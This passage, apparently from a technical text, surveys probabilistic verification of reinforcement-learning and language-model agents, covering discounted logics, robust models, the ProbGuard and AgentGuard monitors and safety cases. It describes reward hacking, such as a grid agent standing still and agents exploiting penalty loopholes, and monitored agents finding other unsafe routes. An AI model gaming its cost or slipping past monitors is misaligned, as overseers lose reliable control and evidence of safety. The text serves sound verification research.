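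The theorem establishes that a learning algorithm with such a guarantee exists for environments with finitely many states. The guarantee does not cover an agent that trains a neural network with PPO, so a network with limited training still needs to be checked.

One of the two main ways to handle objectives without a deadline is to make the distant future count for less. Alur, Bastani and colleagues study a logic that does this in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*. Reaching the goal after n steps is worth λⁿ, where λ is below 1, and staying safe for n steps is worth 1 − λⁿ. PAC learning is possible again in this logic, but a policy's value is not its probability of success. With λ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal after 69 steps has a value of about 0.5, and so does an unreliable policy that reaches it immediately half the time and otherwise never.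 If a formula uses several discount factors, the best policy may also need unlimited memory.

The other approach translates the formula into an average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. An ordinary reward for the visit has no effect, because a single reward vanishes in the average over an endless run. The paper instead uses a reward machine, which has a small memory. It counts the visits and gives 1 point per step while the count is exactly one. The paper proves that a reward machine can translate every LTL formula without changing which policies are best, and that an agent can learn such a policy in the limit. But it is impossible to calculate in advance how much training is enough, so the developer has to test the result. Shao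 (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, objects that earlier LTL methods that guarantee an optimal policy need a great deal of data, and that it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantee depends.

### When the cost misses the harm

All of these methods assume that the cost measures the harm. If it doesn't, training can keep the cost low while the harm continues. In the driving task above, the cost depends on the number of steps inside the unsafe area, so driving through it quickly adds less cost than driving through it slowly, even though a collision at high speed does more damage. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a step just over the speed limit adds as much cost as a step at twice the limit. An agent that gets more reward for going faster would do best to take its 25 permitted steps over the limit at full speed.

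The penalty for overspending can also have loopholes. In Sauté RL, it applies at each step after the budget runs out, but the driving task ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that overspends just before arriving therefore receives the penalty only a few times.

Alur and colleagues use the common term "reward hacking" for undesired behaviour that results from a badly specified reward. Gros and colleagues' grid agent, which apparently avoided collisions by standing still, is a mild case from 2025. It caused no harm, but anyone who looked only at collisions would have considered it excellent. The double pendulum agents are closer to the objection, because their average cost met the limit while individual runs went far over it.

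The best reply is to verify quantities that played no part in training. A checker can bound any such quantity that the model records, without retraining the agent. For the driving robot, a tester could add up the speeds at which it enters the unsafe area and compute how often the total exceeds a limit. The agent could not have adapted to this total during training, so a good result is stronger evidence than a low training cost. Sootla and colleagues instead measured their agents on the same cost used in training, and Heck and colleagues tested for the bad states that their shield guards against.

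A separate cost helps only if somebody thinks of the harm and the model represents it. If the simulator doesn't include damage to the floor, no reward structure can measure it. A cost that closely resembles the training cost may omit the same harm.

The cost may not stay separate from training for long, either. A developer whose agent fails the check will probably change the training and try again, and after several rounds the check has become part of the training. Gross did this openly by having a language model repair a network using feedback from the model checker. If the check is exhaustive, the final result is still correct for the property it covers, however many attempts came before, but it is weaker evidence about the harm the property stands for. If the check uses simulated runs, even whether the agent satisfies the property becomes doubtful, because every further attempt is another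 chance to pass by luck. The developer can correct for this as they would when checking many properties, or reserve one cost for a single final test.

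## When the model is learned from data or is wrong

An exhaustive check covers every path in a model, but the probabilities in the model may be wrong. Suppose a fast try at the door works with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, perhaps because the hinges have stiffened. If the robot always tries fast, its mean energy use rises by a seventh, from 2.5 units to 2/0.7, or about 2.86. Its chance of failing to open the door within 6 units more than triples, from 0.2³ to 0.3³, or from 0.8% to 2.7%. A battery that suffices for 99% of doors now has to hold 8 units instead of 6.

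Every further try multiplies the ratio between the real and modeled failure probabilities by 1.5. With 12 units the robot has six tries, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.0064% in the model but 0.073% in reality, more than eleven times as high. Very small failure probabilities, such as the 3 in 10 billion for the best platelet policy, are therefore the least reliable when the inputs are uncertain.

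### How errors grow with the length of a run

A general bound limits the damage. Let ε be the largest error in a single step, meaning that in no state does the model misjudge the probability of any set of next states by more than ε. For any event whose outcome is clear after H steps,

|P_model(event) − P_true(event)| ≤ H · ε.

To see why, we can imagine running the model and the real system side by side, matching their random draws as closely as possible. While both are in the same state, they move to different states at the next step with probability at most ε. The probability that they diverge within H steps is therefore at most Hε, and runs that never diverge have the same outcome.

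For three tries at the door, ε is 0.1 and the bound is 0.3, far above the actual difference of 0.019, because most runs end after one try. The bound is much tighter for the patrolling robot, which each second finishes its shift with probability 0.0001, collides with probability 0.0001 and otherwise continues. If the true collision probability is 0.0002 per second, the chance of a collision within 1,000 seconds is 17.3% instead of 9.1%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, and the bound is 10.

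If every step uses at least c units, we know within r/c steps whether a run stays within a budget of r units. This limits H to r/c, so the error is at most εr/c. The error in an average can be larger. If each step uses up to C units, the mean total over H steps can be off by about CεH²/2, because two runs that diverge early can use different amounts at every later step.

Without a time limit, no bound of this kind exists. Over an unlimited shift, the same error of 0.0001 changes the patrolling robot's collision probability from one half to two thirds. If all its per-second probabilities were a thousand times smaller, an error of 0.0000001 would have the same effect.

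### Checking against the worst case

In a robust MDP, each transition probability is known only to lie in a given set, and the checker computes the result for the worst values in these sets. Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game between the agent, which picks actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks probabilities. The Bellman equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + min Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

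where the minimum runs over all the probabilities that nature may choose for action a in state s. For a trained agent the action is already fixed, so only the minimum remains. For a cost, nature maximises instead.

Suppose the robot's owner has tested the careful try thoroughly and the fast one hardly at all, so the careful try's success probability is between 0.94 and 0.96 and the fast one's is between 0.7 and 0.9. With 4 units and the original figures, two fast tries were better than one careful try, by 0.96 to 0.95. In the worst case, two fast tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and one careful try with probability 0.94, so the robust policy is to make one careful try. The table of budget levels is calculated as before, using the worst-case probability in each line.

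When an action has only two outcomes, the worst probability is at one end of the interval. With more outcomes, the checker first gives each outcome its minimum probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and raising each one to its maximum until none is left. For example, a step may lead to a collision (0.05 to 0.2), a delay (0.1 to 0.4) or arrival (0.5 to 0.8). The minimums add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The checker uses 0.15 of this to raise the collision probability to 0.2, and the other 0.2 to raise the delay probability to 0.3. PRISM and Storm both support such interval models.

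The calculation assumes that the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others, which is known as rectangularity. Under this assumption, if the sets of possible probabilities are convex, as intervals are, a checker can evaluate a policy in polynomial time, and some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal. Without any independence between states, evaluating even a single policy is NP-hard.

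Treating uncertain probabilities as independent can make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to the east door or the west door. The east door opens only when the wind is from the east, and the west door only when it is not. The wind is from the east between 10% and 90% of the time, but the exact frequency is unknown. The robot gets in with probability 0.5 whatever that frequency is, but a checker that treats the doors as independent uses the worst case for each, a 10% chance of being open, and reports 0.1. This is still a valid lower bound, because the true combination is among those the checker covers, but it could lead an engineer to reject a good robot.

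Suilen and colleagues report that, with independence between states and actions and memoryless policies for both the agent and nature, it makes no difference whether nature chooses the probabilities once or again at every step. So the bound still holds if the hinges stiffen and loosen during the day, as long as the probability stays within its interval.

### Getting the sets from data

The usual way to obtain the sets is to put a confidence interval around each observed frequency. Suppose 80% of the recorded fast tries worked. Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence then gives:

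| Recorded tries | Success probability of a fast try | Guaranteed probability of opening the door within 6 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.664 to 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 1,000 | 0.757 to 0.843 | 0.986 |
| 10,000 | 0.786 to 0.814 | 0.990 |

A model that used exactly 0.8 would give 0.992 in every row. The owner needs about 7,700 recorded tries to prove by this method that the 0.99 requirement is met. In larger models, the intervals for all transitions must hold at once, so each must be wider.

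The result is a PAC guarantee, in which the 99% is the share of doors that the robot opens and the 95% is the confidence that the recorded tries were not misleading. More data can raise the confidence but cannot make the robot better at opening doors.

These sets allow for errors in the model's numbers but don't cover events the model leaves out. If nobody has recorded a jammed door and the model has no state for one, an interval around 0.8 will not add it. Many robust methods also require the modeller to decide beforehand which transitions are possible.

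Planning for the worst case can be too strict when some values are far more likely than others. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose chance of crashing depends on the weather. The operator can use past records to estimate how likely a safe flight is on a random day, instead of preparing for the worst weather.

### Agents that come without a model

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the next step, such as running a command or sending a file. The language models that crossed the frozen lake had a known MDP, but nobody has written an MDP for an assistant that repairs software or cooks dinner.

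Probabilistic checks of such agents are rare. Of the 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour reviewed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), 13 rest on temporal logic but only one uses a Markov model. The review is incomplete, since the same team repeated the search in September 2026 and found 11 more studies that met their criteria, including another that learns an MDP. The review also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims.

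*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) is the only study with a Markov model, which it builds from recordings of the agent. An expert first lists yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a household agent is in the kitchen, whether the stove is on, and whether the agent has been away for too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard translates every recording, or trace, into a sequence of these states and counts how often one follows another. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, the counts give a probability of 31/184, or about 17%, for that transition. It also adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a short record does not make rare events look impossible.

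From this Markov chain, PRISM computes for each state the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o mini:

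| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour but leaves nine in ten tasks unfinished. A warning removes about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour and leaves far fewer tasks unfinished.

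They also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules, in seven simulated scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation. With θ = 0.3, the monitor warned before every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The longest warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but three of the seven came less than a second ahead. One of those came only 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the calculation takes. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so this figure is weak evidence that it can predict violations.

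### Thirty traces

ProbGuard's PAC guarantee uses a bound for questions without a time limit. Under this bound, the error in the probability of reaching a state is at most B times the largest error in a transition probability, where B is calculated from the chain. B was between 1 and 481 for the household models but between 10⁷ and 10⁸ for the driving models, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. The patrolling robot has the same problem.

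For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 traces. For driving, the number is impractical unless the tool stops adding 1 to the counts and guarantees only the property it monitors, in which case it needs between 185 and 1,016 traces. Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per task or scenario in their experiments, which they say is far too few for a guarantee. The probabilities that the monitor computes are therefore only estimates, and the evidence that the monitor works is the measured drop in unsafe behaviour.

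### Learning the model while the agent runs

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, argues that a proof from before deployment may no longer hold once an agent operates in the real world. AgentGuard therefore learns its model during operation. A developer defines the states and actions and adds a line of code that logs each transition. A background process updates an MDP from the observed frequencies, and Storm checks it repeatedly. If a result crosses a threshold, the tool can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

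The example is RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Koohestani proposes computing the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of cycles before the agent finishes. A very high number of cycles would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop.

These maximum and minimum queries describe the best that any choice of tools could achieve, but the agent may choose worse. To evaluate the agent's actual behavior, the checker has to weight each action by how often the agent picks it, as Gross and Spieker did for policies that choose at random. AgentGuard's logs contain these frequencies. In Koohestani's example, after a hypothesis, the agent uses one search tool 75% of the time and another 25%.

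The paper describes a proof of concept and reports no measured results. It also gives no intervals around the learned frequencies, so an agent that succeeded in its first two runs would appear to always succeed. Another limitation is that a developer has to define the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building them from traces.

### Accumulated cost in these tools

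Neither tool limits the probability that a run goes over a budget. AgentGuard comes closer in its aims, since Koohestani names the probability of failure "within a given time interval / budget" as the kind of question to ask. But its cost query returns an average number of cycles. With a reward structure for tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge, Storm could answer the question directly:

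P=? [ F tokens≤50000 fixed ]

The tool would have to log the tokens used in each step and keep the agent's own choice frequencies in the model. The limit of 50,000 is made up.

ProbGuard checks whether an agent ever reaches an unsafe state and, for traffic rules, whether it responds in time. One rule requires the car to stop within 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds, of a yellow light. To check this rule, the tool adds a countdown to the state. This is the same unfolding as for the robot's battery, with time as the budget. A countdown of money or energy would work the same way.

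### What the states leave out

The stove example has no such countdown, and this causes a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose the agent leaves the kitchen for one errand per task while the stove is on. Half the errands take 2 minutes and half take 12, and the limit is 10. The state records only whether the agent has been away for 10 minutes yet, so minute one and minute nine are the same state. From many traces with one step per minute, the tool would estimate that an agent in this state stays away with probability 10/12, returns with probability 1/12 and exceeds the limit with probability 1/12. The predicted risk of eventually exceeding the limit is therefore 50% at every minute before the limit.

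In reality, an agent that is still away after three minutes is on a long errand and certain to exceed the limit. A monitor with θ = 0.3 would never warn, because the predicted probability of staying safe remains at 0.5. One with θ = 0.7 would warn at the start of every errand, and half of the warnings would be false. The state is not Markovian, because the future depends on how long the agent has been away, which the state does not include. Adding the minutes to the state solves the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a poorly chosen set of states.

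*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, the aircraft study described earlier, handles coarse states more safely. It assumes the worst advice for each cell, and also that every outcome leads to the worst reachable cell. Large cells can therefore make it overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. However, this requires a known model of how the aircraft move, and nobody has an equivalent for an agent in a kitchen.

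### When the agent or its surroundings change

A learned model describes past behavior. Suppose the robot has recorded 10,000 fast tries with a success rate of 80%, and then the hinges rust and the rate drops to 50%. After 100 more tries, the overall frequency is still 79.7%. If the tool used only the latest 100 tries, it would detect the change, but its interval would extend 0.14 on either side of the estimate. A tool that learns during operation has to trade quick detection of changes against precision, and AgentGuard uses plain frequencies, which give no extra weight to recent data.

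The agent can change too, for example when a provider replaces the language model behind it or when training continues. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that estimates of a world model's error usually assume fixed data, while a changing policy leads the agent to new places. For example, a warehouse robot that trained mainly in the main corridor may discover a shortcut, which its model predicts is safe because it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified and to compare the model with reality continuously, but this is a research agenda and has not been tested as a system.

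A monitor can also change the behavior of the agent it monitors. ProbGuard learns its chain from traces recorded before deployment and does not update them. Once it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent may be in a situation that the traces don't cover, and the chain may no longer predict what the agent will do next. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

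### Risk bounds without a model of the agent

Another approach is to bound the risk of what an agent has already done together with the tool call it is about to make. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this using only probabilities about the data and the tools, without predicting what the agent will do.

In their example, an agent removes confidential passages from file A, combines the result with file B and tries to email it to another company. File A is confidential with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the email leaks something with probability

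0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the tool may fail precisely on the kind of passage that file A contains. The probability of a leak through A can then be as high as 0.1, and if it never coincides with a leak through B, the total is 0.3. A company that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would block this one only if it used the 0.3 figure. The danger is clearer when the same tool is run twice. If the two runs fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.01, but if the tool misses the same passage both times, it is still 0.1.

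Finding the exact worst case takes exponential time, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve an easier optimisation problem whose answer is never below the exact one. They tested this method on recorded runs from two benchmarks for agents that use commands and tools, with risk thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The method blocked every call whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and at least 98% of the calls it blocked did exceed it. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the calls above the threshold on one benchmark and 79% to 92% on the other. The method took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average.

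The proof already guarantees the perfect detection rate, so the useful finding from the tests is that the method rarely blocks too much. The tests covered only small cases, for which the exact answer was available, and used random numbers for most of the input probabilities, so they do not show how many real leaks the method would prevent.

The bound becomes useless on long runs. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 63% if the files are independent, but 100% in the worst case. The method also requires fixed rules for how each tool passes on confidential data, and nobody can write those in advance for a script that the agent writes during the run. Its failure rates hold only if an attacker cannot influence them.

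The same issue affects accumulated costs. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing and costs 1 unit if it fails. The expected total is 1 unit, however the failures are related. The probability of losing 5 units or more is 0.34% if the failures are independent, and 1% if all calls fail together or not at all. It reaches 20% in the worst case, where exactly five calls fail in one run out of five and none fail in the others. An engineer who knows only the failure rate of each call can therefore calculate the average total exactly, but can estimate the risk of going over budget only very roughly.

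### What a safety case has to state

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, finds that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards. It identifies a missing link between requirements, simulations, operational evidence and documents an auditor can use. A reward-bounded result could help provide that link, but only if its assumptions are stated with it.

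Take the claim that the robot opens at least 99% of doors with 6 units of energy each, at 95% confidence. Its safety case would need entries like these, with invented details:

| What to state | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Model | The door is closed or open, each try is independent of the last, and no door jams. The policy is "always fast". |
| Evidence | 10,000 fast tries on 50 doors in one building, of which 8,000 worked |
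| Cost measured | Energy used during tries, without driving or waiting |
| Horizon | One door, at most three tries |
| Conditions of use | The same building, the same software, and indoor temperatures |

With this information, a reviewer can find weaknesses that would not be visible from the 99% alone. For instance, the 50 doors may not be alike. If a fast try works with probability 0.95 on half of them and 0.65 on the rest, the overall success rate is still 0.8, but the chance of failing within 6 units rises from 0.8% to about 2.2% (the average of 0.05³ and 0.35³). The mean energy use rises only from 2.5 to 2.59 units, so a reviewer who looked at the average would probably not notice. The 10,000 tries do not help either, because they were made at only 50 doors.

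The horizon matters because people may apply the bound to a longer run than it covers. A robot that fails at 1% of doors will fail about ten times a day if it opens a thousand doors a day. The reviewer can see from the cost entry what the 6 units leave out. A badly chosen cost can fail to measure the actual harm, as the training experiments showed.

The conditions of use need a test that can fail during operation. The owner could withdraw the claim if fewer than 750 of the latest 1,000 tries worked. This test would almost never fail while the true success probability is 0.8, and it would almost certainly detect a drop to 0.7. It would usually miss a drop to 0.77, which would already make the claim false because the robot would fail at 1.2% of doors.
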